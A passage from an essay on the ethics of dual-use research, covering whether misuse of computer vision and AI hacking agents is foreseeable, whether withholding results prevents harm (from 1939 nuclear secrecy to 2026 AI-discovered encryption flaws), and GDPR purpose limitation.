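Small errors also accumulate when many patents cite a paper. Suppose that each patent has a 30 per cent chance of containing one of the 57 words for a reason unrelated to surveillance. A paper cited by five such patents would then have about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of being counted as used in surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues think that their counts are too low, if anything, because their software could read only the abstracts of some patents. This does cause undercounting, but it affected only a small number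 of patents.

A more basic problem is that the category is too broad. The team defines surveillance as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people, which includes a self-driving car's detection of pedestrians. In 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, co-author Luca Soldaini defends this by pointing out that such cars record people without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. That is a good reason to worry about what happens to the footage, but it doesn't make detecting a child in order to brake a misuse of computer vision. Under the team's scheme, Ines's paper would count as extracting data about whole bodies even if only mountain rescuers ever used her code.

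Patents are also weak evidence of what anyone has built. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes Chinese patents for monitoring the public, including criteria that would class people as high-risk if they posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month or stayed indoors for a week. It leaves open whether all of these systems will go into service.

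This last weakness matters less for foresight, however, because a patent is public and shows that somebody thought of a use and considered it worth protecting. Before publishing, Ines could have looked up the patents that cite the papers she built on. If many of them described street cameras and security guards, she would have learned what sort of customer is interested in work like hers. The study is therefore better evidence of what researchers could find out than of what they had in mind.

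### A much lower estimate

Published criticism of the study is hard to find. Jathan Sadowski agreed with its conclusion in a commentary published alongside it in Nature. In a statement from Trinity College Dublin, Abeba Birhane, one of the study's researchers, rejected the "general narrative" that only a small part of computer vision research is harmful. An earlier study seems to support that narrative.

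Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) estimated in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* that only 5.5 per cent of computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 (roughly 14,000 out of 260,000) were about visual surveillance. They used a language model to identify the tasks mentioned in papers' titles and abstracts, and counted six of them as surveillance: recognising faces, recognising the same person in different images, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system. The share hardly changed over the five years.

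The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Acharya and colleagues looked at what researchers said they were working on, across English-language papers in the whole field. Kalluri and colleagues looked at what later patents mentioned, and included only those papers from one leading conference that at least one patent had cited. Acharya and colleagues call their count conservative because they left out tasks such as removing noise from images, which improves surveillance footage as well as wedding photographs.

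Researchers working on one of the six tasks can usually foresee the kind of misuse in as much detail as Heather Douglas requires. A method for recognising the same person on several cameras will help anyone who wants to follow that person through a city. Acharya and colleagues note that governments could use crowd counting to monitor protests. Even detecting attempts to fool face recognition, which helps banks prevent fraud, could stop journalists and activists from hiding their identities.

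Researchers who work on general tasks, such as detecting objects of every kind, can foresee less about how their work will be misused. The most common general-purpose tasks appeared in about half of the computer vision papers from 2019. Kalluri and colleagues' results suggest that surveillance patents will cite many of these papers too, but from this a researcher can conclude only that some use in surveillance is likely.

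Ines is somewhere in between. Kalluri and colleagues would count her paper as surveillance research, but Acharya and colleagues probably would not, because finding people in images is not one of the six tasks. Her method is still specific enough that she can see it would work on a crowd in a public square.

### Researchers who build programs that attack

Misuse is easiest to foresee when the program does exactly what it was built to do. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems. Companies use such agents for penetration testing, which means arranging an attack on their own network to find its weaknesses. The same agents can attack a company that never agreed to be tested.

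The researchers mentioned in 57 per cent of the papers that someone could misuse their agent, but they reported a concrete countermeasure in only 15 per cent. This could be reporting a weakness to the company that could fix it, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, or advising defenders specifically on how to resist AI attackers. If general security advice also counts, the share rises to about a third.

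The researchers were much more careful about their own laboratories. In 91 per cent of the papers, they explained how they had kept the agent from doing damage during the experiment, for instance by confining it to an isolated network. Yet half of the teams released their code or printed the instructions that made the model attack. Of these teams, 70 per cent mentioned dual use, compared with 44 per cent of the others.

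The other 43 per cent of papers didn't mention that a hacking program could help hackers, but it's hard to believe the researchers hadn't noticed. Some may have thought it too obvious to state, and others may have expected trouble from reviewers if they raised it. The 57 per cent figure therefore probably understates how often researchers foresaw misuse.

The audit is more informative about what researchers do after they recognise a risk. Of the 31 papers that mentioned dual use, only seven reported a concrete countermeasure. On the wide view, researchers who recognised a risk were reckless, and not merely negligent, if that risk was unreasonable. Happe and Cito partly defend them by pointing out that most of the agents used well-known attacks, so ordinary precautions would already help against them.

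The researchers rarely considered how the danger might grow. They discussed how better language models would affect their agent in nine papers, mostly as an improvement, but added in only two that better models would also make it more useful to criminals. This omission is serious because an agent that fails at most tasks today may succeed with next year's model, even if nobody changes its code. Researchers can therefore foresee the right kind of misuse and still badly underestimate the harm.

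### What journal editors notice

Editors have less invested in a paper than its authors do, so they might notice misuse that the authors missed. Oltmann (2015), in *Dual Use Research*, sent a survey to 7,500 senior editors of scientific journals. Of the life-science editors who replied, 4.8 per cent had faced a decision on whether to publish dual-use research, and 38.9 per cent of those decided against it. In other sciences, 7.2 per cent had faced the decision, and 48.4 per cent of those declined to publish.

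Only about one editor in ten replied (roughly 760 people), so the refusal rates come from a few dozen editors at most. Editors who had encountered the problem may also have been more willing to answer. The survey shows that some editors outside biology identify papers as dual-use research, but not whether they were right, because nobody followed up on the rejected papers to see whether they would have done harm.

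Editors can also overlook a problem they have no name for. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey by David Resnik and colleagues in which 155 life-science journals took part. Only 7.7 per cent had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8 per cent had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers but had never heard the term. Another apparently thought a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

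Sometimes a single question is enough to make researchers consider misuse. The drug-discovery researchers whose model designed toxic molecules had never thought about misuse until a conference invited them to discuss it. They had failed to foresee it because they hadn't looked, which the wide view counts as a fault.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma makes it hard to time a review of research, and it is also a more general reason to doubt that people can foresee misuse. David Collingridge set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as saying, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, change is hard by the time the need is clear because people and institutions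 have adjusted their behaviour to the technology, and those who benefit from it resist control. The Danish DNA database fits this description, since police had used it to investigate burglaries before parliament considered such a use.

Taken literally, though, Collingridge's claim is too strong. He was writing about a technology's social consequences, which depend on future prices, laws and habits. Ines can predict that her program will work on street cameras, because that follows from how it finds people, even if she can't predict how many cameras a city will have in 20 years or who will control them. The dilemma is much harder for a researcher with a very general result, who can only guess at the applications.

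Published code also differs from the technologies Collingridge had in mind, because its author can lose control of it on the day of release, long before anyone depends on it. Paul's database is closer to Collingridge's model. The city can easily delete old records in the first year, but deleting them becomes harder once fare inspectors and detectives rely on them.

Collingridge concluded that people should prefer technologies they can still correct after discovering a mistake. This makes the demand for foresight more reasonable. Paul doesn't have to predict every future request to see that a city with one month of records will have fewer records that can be misused than a city with ten years of them.

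### Judging foresight after the event

After police have used a program to find and arrest people, it is easy to see how the program could be misused that way. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was because one knows it happened. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different endings to different groups. People who were told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who weren't told one, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

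This is a problem for any test that asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen, since the people who apply it usually know what happened. A committee that investigates Ines will find it hard to read her paper as if it were only about lost hikers. It would do better to give the paper to specialists who haven't heard about the arrests and ask them what could go wrong.

Investigators can make a related mistake by studying only the cases that ended badly. Suppose that 1,000 teams publish methods for finding people in images, that all the methods work on any footage, and that 50 of them lead to wrongful arrests. An investigator who reads only those 50 papers may see the ability to work on any footage as a clear warning sign, but a researcher who noticed it in advance could have concluded only that there was a 5 per cent chance of wrongful arrests.

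A 5 per cent chance of misuse may still be enough to require precautions, particularly if they take little money or effort. Ines should answer for ignoring a 5 per cent risk rather than a certainty.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to assess the dangers of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended use. It defines such misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is the one the provider gives in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

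This standard concerns the kind of misuse. A company can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which customer would misuse its product, or that it never considered misuse. Here the law resembles Forge's wide view. But the definition is partly circular, because it defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. Regulators and courts still have to decide how obvious or likely the behaviour must be.

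Most academic research is outside the Act, which exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, which include some of the uses that would worry Ines most.

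If a company builds Ines's method into a high-risk product, it has to assess how customers might misuse that product. Ines has no such duty when she publishes a paper. This division makes sense because the company knows its product and customers much better than she does. But by the time the company makes its assessment, other people may have been using her code for years. The exemption limits her legal duties but doesn't settle what she could have foreseen.

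### What evidence would settle the question

None of these studies compares what researchers predicted with what later happened. To do that, someone would have to ask researchers before publication which misuses they expected and how likely they thought each was. Other people, who hadn't seen the predictions, would then have to track how the work was actually used for perhaps ten years, through evidence such as purchasing records, court cases and journalists' investigations. They would still miss much of what secret services do.

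Anyone could now run a rough test by comparing the impact statements that NeurIPS collected in 2020 with how people have used the research since. The statements rarely give probabilities, so the test could show only whether researchers had thought of the kinds of misuse that occurred.

A proper test would also count false alarms. Suppose five papers out of 100 lead to serious misuse, and reviewers raise concerns about 30 papers, including four of those five. They have caught 80 per cent of the dangerous papers, but 26 of their 30 warnings were mistaken. That record would be good enough to justify asking the 30 teams a few more questions, but a poor basis for refusing to publish all their papers.

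The test should also include people from outside the field, such as police officers, civil-liberties lawyers and former intelligence analysts. If they predicted misuse much better than the researchers did, Ines's main duty would be to consult them. If nobody could do better than the average for the field, she should start from that average and distrust her feeling that her project is different. If specialists were good at predicting the kind of misuse but poor at predicting its likelihood, Forge and Heather Douglas would have most of the information their views require, while people who weigh expected value would still have to guess the probabilities.

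## Does withholding or refusing research prevent the harm?

Suppose Ines rightly predicts that police will use her code against demonstrators, so she deletes it. If another laboratory publishes a similar method a year later, she has delayed both the police and the mountain rescuers by only a year. Researchers often defend risky work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. This argument depends on replaceability, the likelihood that someone else would produce the same result if this researcher did not.

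### What replaceability does to the expected harm

Thomas Douglas's flu project had an expected loss of 2,500 lives on the assumption that nobody else would make the discovery. Suppose instead that others would make it with probability *q*, and that a second discovery would add nothing to the danger. Abstaining then has an expected loss of 2,500 × *q* lives, so going ahead makes things worse by

2,500 − 2,500*q* = 2,500 × (1 − *q*)

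If *q* is 0.9, the scientist's decision causes an expected 250 deaths. If *q* is 0.99, it causes 25, and if others are certain to succeed, it causes none. No value of *q* makes the decision save lives. Replaceability therefore shows at most that doing harmful research makes no difference, which is a poor reason to spend three years on it.

The same factor also reduces the benefits. If the chance of an attack were 2 per cent instead of 5, the project would save 500 lives in expectation, but the scientist could take credit for only 500 × (1 − *q*) of them. Researchers who say that a rival would have published anyway should discount the good they expect to do as much as the harm.

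Going ahead can become the better choice if the scientist is more careful than her rival. Suppose she would leave out details that help terrorists, reducing the chance of an attack to 3 per cent. The expected loss from going ahead is then 3,000 − 2,500 = 500 lives, compared with 2,500 × *q* if she abstains, so she should go ahead if *q* is above 0.2. But this holds only if her paper stops the rival from publishing the details. If he would publish them regardless, her care helps only when there is no rival, and going ahead is worse than abstaining by 500 × (1 − *q*) lives.

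It can also change if an early discovery gives defenders time. Suppose she tells only vaccine makers, and their head start reduces the chance of an attack from 5 to 3 per cent after the rival publishes. If *q* is 0.9, the expected loss falls from 2,250 lives to 450, but she must add the risk of a leak from her own laboratory.

The scientist may also be able to change *q*, the probability that someone else does the work. If ten other laboratories would each independently do it with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A public refusal that persuades five of them not to do it lowers that chance to 67 per cent. Her public refusal would then save about 820 lives in expectation, compared with about 270 if she refused quietly, so persuading others can matter more than abstaining.

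### Taking part when it makes no difference

Some philosophers think it can be wrong to take part in harmful work even if refusing would change nothing. In a 1973 example, Bernard Williams imagines George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he declines, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only outcomes matter, George should accept, because he would work more slowly than the other chemist. Williams objects that this reasoning treats George merely as a means of producing results and ignores each person's special responsibility for his own actions.

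Christopher Kutz gives a different reason in his 2000 book *Complicity*. He argues that people are accountable for a group's harm if they intentionally take part in the group's project, whether or not their own part made a difference. By this principle, each of the five men who stabbed a sixth is accountable, and so is an engineer who joins a company that tracks dissidents and says that someone else would soon have filled the vacancy. The principle doesn't make Ines accountable, because she never joined such a project.

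Jonathan Glover argued in 1975 that small contributions count even for people who care only about outcomes. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl, so none of them makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet all the villagers go hungry. The hundreds of researchers who each make image recognition slightly better are in a similar position. However, Glover's argument is about contributions that add up, so it doesn't answer the claim that a rival would make whatever contribution Ines withheld.

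### Nuclear secrecy in 1939 and 1940

The best-documented attempt to withhold research began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. In 1935, Szilard suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought, correctly at the time, that his idea for a chain reaction was unworkable, and scientific secrecy was foreign to them.

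In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible. Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. Joliot-Curie's team did not reply, and in March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, had independently found the same thing. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and delayed the Columbia papers.

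Szilard and his friends then proposed a scheme that reduced the penalty for waiting. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and the editor of the main American physics journal joined in.

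The French still had to agree. They believed in the open fellowship of scientists, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing money for nuclear power if others published first. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken press report had led them to think an American team had already announced the key result. On 7 April, Joliot-Curie cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". Later that month, his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, then alerted their governments, which began to support research.

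The French thought they were highly replaceable because they assumed that physicists everywhere were doing the same experiment. According to Weart, only the Columbia group was, and it was willing to wait. The French estimate of *q* was therefore too high, at least for the next few months. Nobody knows how long secrecy would have lasted, since German and Soviet physicists already understood why a chain reaction mattered.

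Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for reactors. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and relied on a rare substance that they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new bomb material, later named plutonium.

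Two physicists at Berkeley nearly undid this in June 1940 when they published a related discovery without noticing its importance for bombs. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journals to send him papers on nuclear fission before printing them. Within a few weeks, his committee of physicists controlled what American journals published on the subject, without government help. Szilard had earlier suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the papers they could not publish, which was a sensible response to the competitive pressure Miller describes.

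Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The claim is hard to test because the German project also lacked money and political priority. But the German error is good evidence that rivals can't always reproduce a result, even when they know what to measure.

Withholding research can also reveal a secret. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Withholding the results from Germany also did not prevent their use in weapons. The idea in Turner's paper led to the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Secrecy affected who got the bomb and when. Someone who judges it only by whether it kept the bomb from Hitler will judge it more favorably than someone who also considers the deaths in Nagasaki.

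### Export controls on encryption

Szilard relied on persuasion, but governments have also used the law to restrict technology. After the Second World War, encryption was mainly a military technology, and the United States restricted its export. Riebe and colleagues describe how these restrictions became harder to maintain as the internet spread and ordinary people needed encryption too. From 1992, American officials repeatedly adjusted the limits and exempted mass-market products. They also considered allowing strong encryption only if someone kept a spare key for the police. Civil-rights activists and programmers fought these plans in the crypto wars, and some deliberately undermined the export rules.

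The best-known of these programmers was Phil Zimmermann, who released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. It soon spread abroad, and American prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. In 2000, the United States lifted most of its restrictions on exporting commercial encryption.

Encryption that one source withheld turned out to be easy for others to develop. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. An earlier case suggests roughly how long a secret can last in this field. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to send secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it quiet, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently invented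 the same system, now called RSA, and announced it in 1977, about four years after Cocks's invention.

The controls also did harm. American companies complied by selling foreigners versions of their products with deliberately weak keys. In 2015, security researchers found that many websites still accepted these weak keys, which put even American users at risk 15 years after the rules had changed. The controls may have helped intelligence agencies read foreign messages in the 1990s, but the agencies have never published the evidence needed to measure that benefit.

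Export law restricts products much more easily than ideas. Riebe and colleagues note that the European Union's control list excludes information and software in the public domain. A licensing office might therefore stop a company from selling a surveillance system based on Ines's method, but anyone can download her code without a licence once she has posted it.

### Controls on intrusion software

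Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences and extracts data from it. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement among states to coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added related controls to their list. They had good reason to, since governments were buying such tools to spy on journalists and activists. The new entry covered the equipment, software and technology used to create, operate or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself.

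Security researchers objected that they needed the same things for defence. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to tell that company how the flaw works, and under a broad reading this would require an export licence. In 2015 the American government proposed rules to apply the agreement, but researchers and companies protested so strongly that it withdrew the draft and asked for changes to the agreement itself. That autumn, legal uncertainty led Hewlett-Packard to pull out of a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers report flaws for prizes.

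The Wassenaar members changed the text in 2017 so that the controls on technology no longer covered sharing information to fix flaws or respond to attacks. Riebe and colleagues also list exceptions for tools that help programmers examine software, for copyright protection, and for programs that owners install to track their equipment. These changes answered the most serious objection, but Riebe and colleagues think defensive and offensive tools have too much in common to be easy to regulate robustly.

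The controls also did not reliably stop the exports they targeted. The European Union began to require individual licences in 2015, and governments are supposed to refuse one if there is a clear risk of internal repression. Yet the Turkish government used the German spyware FinFisher in 2016 and 2017, although Germany had never approved its export. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers over the sales. Unlike a researcher's refusal to write the program, a licensing rule can give prosecutors grounds to act even when it has failed to prevent an export.

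### Individual refusals

An individual's refusal is a better test than a law of whether a researcher can be replaced, because it removes one person and leaves everyone else free to continue. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* notes that several scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, or considered joining, were unsure whether they should take part. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the project continued without him.

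Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked during the Second World War on predicting the paths of aircraft so that guns could hit them. In January 1947, *The Atlantic* published his letter refusing to send a wartime report to a researcher who worked on guided missiles at an aircraft company. Wiener wrote that he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He admitted that the company could get the report elsewhere with enough effort, which made his refusal only a "pro forma" protest. But he was glad of the chance to raise the moral issue.

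He was right about his report. It came out as a book in 1949, and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had published much of the same theory in 1941. Missile research continued. The letter is a better example of trying to influence others than of trying to keep mathematics from an army.

Joseph Redmon's withdrawal was closer to Ines's situation. He had created YOLO, a fast and freely available program for finding objects, including people, in images. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and privacy risks. Other researchers published a fourth version of YOLO that April, a company released a fifth in June, and many more have followed.

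For improvements to YOLO, then, *q* was close to 1 and the delay was hardly noticeable. But Redmon's successors started from code he had already released, so the case is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if he had withheld it. Other fast detection programs existed by 2016, which suggests the field would have moved in the same direction, perhaps more slowly.

These cases are also a biased sample. People hear about a refusal when a well-known researcher announces it, usually in a crowded field where others can take over. If a graduate student drops an unusual idea and nobody else has it for 20 years, the decision goes unnoticed. Famous refusals therefore probably make researchers look more replaceable than they are.

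### Openness and delay

Supporters of openness argue that defenders, not only attackers, learn from published research. A company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it. Supporters of delay reply that attackers can act on the day of publication, while defenders often need months. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* regards the choice between openness and secrecy as too simple, because biological information doesn't divide neatly into safe and dangerous parts.

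Software companies and security researchers have settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows some time for a repair, and then publishes. Google's security team usually allows 90 days. This works because there is a maker who can fix the problem and a way to deliver the fix.

Ines has no one to tell who could fix the problem. If she warned demonstrators 90 days before releasing her code, they could not change their faces or the way they walk. Publication might help them campaign for a law against tracking, but that takes years. The argument that defenders also learn from publication is therefore much weaker for surveillance tools than for security flaws.

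OpenAI tried a different kind of delay in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company feared people would use it for disinformation and spam. In February it released a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two graduate students had released their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Because there was no comparison group, it is impossible to tell whether the delay helped or there was little danger in the first place. Replication took about six months, so a longer delay would have achieved little.

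### How laboratories disclosed AI-discovered flaws in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, and their makers had to decide what to publish. They published most openly when defenders had the least to do. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), Anthropic reported in July that one of its models had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without noticing the problem. Its designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK from the American government's selection process. HAWK was still only a candidate standard, so Anthropic could publish the weakness without exposing systems that depended on an adopted one.

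In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper. Keys of this length are left over from older systems. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Anyone still using the short keys could therefore already protect themselves by switching to longer ones, and the announcement gave them another reason to do so.

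Anthropic was more cautious later that month with findings about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It first shared the findings privately with several cryptographers. It published them on 30 November, and a new group of outside experts released an assessment that they did not break any standard in use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praises this approach and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But rumours spread before publication, and news of the expert group made them worse. The preparations for disclosure hinted that there was something to disclose, as the silence of the American physics journals had.

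The hardest case came within days, on 2 December, when American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

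A small software update can't fix a weakness in the underlying mathematics. Users have to move to different methods, which can take years. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own deadlines from several years away to the first half of 2027. The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it was for OpenAI in 2019, because defenders can use the delay to change methods.

Secrecy also caused harm, however. The government did not say which methods were affected, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes the dire speculation that followed. Some people feared that banks would be vulnerable within days. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that frightened organisations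 will rush to replace their encryption without the years of testing this needs, and that important systems will fail as a result.

Soghoian also asks whether the National Security Agency already knew of the weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can have reasons to keep a flaw secret other than giving defenders time. The American government has a procedure for weighing these interests, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and probably inapplicable to flaws in mathematics. A researcher who withholds a finding from everyone but a government is therefore also choosing who may use it.

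The dispute soon moved from publishing to research itself. Responding to reports that the National Security Agency was considering restrictions on the use of AI in cryptography research, Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that such restrictions would leave Americans more exposed, because researchers would find fewer weaknesses in time to repair them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing down discovery, since adversaries could find the same things anyway.

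Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite the same argument, want to keep doing the research. The argument can still be right despite these interests, and two companies finding weaknesses independently within months supports it. But both companies are American and have some of the most capable models in the world, so their success is weak evidence of how soon a criminal gang could do the same. The argument for continuing research is strongest when the finders can keep the results secure and defenders use the time this gives them, the same conditions under which the sign changed in the flu example.

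### What evidence would settle the question

The main thing to measure is how long others take to find a withheld result. In a 2017 study of about 200 secret software flaws, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders find and disclose 5.7 per cent of such a collection in a year. Trey Herr and colleagues examined a different set of flaws in the same year and put the rate of rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent. At a constant yearly rate of 6 per cent, a flaw would have a 73 per cent chance of remaining secret for five years (0.94⁵). At 20 per cent, the chance would be 33 per cent.

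Both estimates contradict the idea that someone else always finds the same thing at once. But they predate AI agents that can search for flaws, and they concern programs, not mathematics or methods for recognising people. New figures would require records of what researchers withheld. A laboratory could deposit a sealed, dated description of each withheld result with a trusted body, which would later compare its date with that of any independent publication of the same result. Withholding would seldom be worth the loss of the benefits if the gap were usually a few weeks, but if it were usually five years, "someone else would do it" would be a much worse excuse than it now seems.

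Researchers would also have to measure how people use the delay. For minor software flaws, companies could publish details after either 60 or 120 days, chosen at random, and compare how many customers had installed the repair and how many were attacked. Such an experiment would be unethical with a dangerous virus or a flaw that exposes every bank. For surveillance, researchers could compare cities that obtained a tool early with similar cities that got it later, and check whether the later ones used the extra time to pass limits on its use. If they did not, the main benefit of a year's delay would have been one less year of tracking for demonstrators.

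## Can a technology be kept to its original purpose?

Paul could have programmed his database to delete every journey after a month. How much blame he deserves for not doing so depends partly on whether the limit would have stayed in place. If it would have stopped the police from following passengers around the city, and taken almost no effort to add, leaving it out was careless. If the city could have switched it off a week later, leaving it out made little difference, and the more important question is whether he should have built the database at all.

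An imperfect limit can still reduce the risk of harm. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the city will eventually use the records to track people, and that automatic deletion would cut this to 20 per cent. Paul would still be responsible for leaving it out, because he could have halved the risk of serious harm with an afternoon's work. Builders can rely on laws that forbid new uses, designs that make them difficult, and contracts in which users promise to avoid them.

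### Purpose limitation

The best-known legal limit is purpose limitation, a rule in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. It bars an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose from using them for an incompatible one. The guidelines of PANELFIT, a European research project, explain the rule as a limit on the power that organisations gain over people from data about them. An organisation may use that power only for the purposes it has declared.

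The organisation must specify its purpose by the time it starts processing the data. The lawyer Thomas Helbing notes that general labels such as "advertising" or "IT security" are too vague. If Paul's city said it was collecting journeys for "transport services", almost any later use would fit, so it has to say something like "refunds for late buses". This partly answers Kornweitz's point that whoever holds power defines a system's purpose. The city still chooses the purpose, but it has to commit to one before it knows what else it will want to do with the data.

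The rule does not forbid every new use. As Funta and Kohlenz (2026) explain, the GDPR permits a change of purpose under narrow conditions, mainly through a compatibility test. The organisation has to consider at least five things:

1. how close the new purpose is to the original one
2. the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
3. how sensitive the data are
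4. what the new use could do to those people
5. what safeguards it has, such as encryption

In *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, Helbing adds that passing this test is not in itself a legal ground for using the data.

Paul's city could probably count how many passengers board at each stop to plan its timetable. That purpose is close to the original one, harms nobody and doesn't require names. Selling the records to a car insurer would almost certainly fail the test. The search for fare-dodgers is harder to judge, because the same office would be using the same data, but passengers who gave their details to get money back could now be fined.

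Some new purposes don't have to pass the GDPR's test of compatibility with the original purpose. Bruegger notes in *Purpose limitation* that the GDPR approves in advance archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics, if the organisation has appropriate safeguards. An organisation can also skip the test if the people concerned consent, or if it relies on a law that is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as national security, defence or the investigation of crime. The GDPR does not cover national security work, and police forces have their own, looser rules.

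Purpose limitation therefore restricts the transport office much more than the police. Kornweitz observes that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override the principle and obtain data from other bodies, such as immigration services. Legislators can also change the purpose, as they did with the British and Norwegian DNA databases. In 2003, the EU opened Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to work out which country should handle each claim. In 2013, it passed a law letting police search the database for suspects.

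Courts sometimes enforce proportionality. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made phone companies store records of everyone's calls, because it intruded on privacy more than the fight against serious crime required. But someone had to bring a case, and the law had been in force for eight years by the time of the ruling.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* loosened its rule on purpose limitation. According to the law firm Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, organisations may now treat some new purposes, including protecting vulnerable people, collecting tax and complying with a legal obligation, as compatible with the original one without weighing them case by case. A minister can extend the list by regulation. The changes make the law more predictable for organisations but less predictable for the people whose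 data they hold, who can't know what a future minister will add.

### TraceTogether

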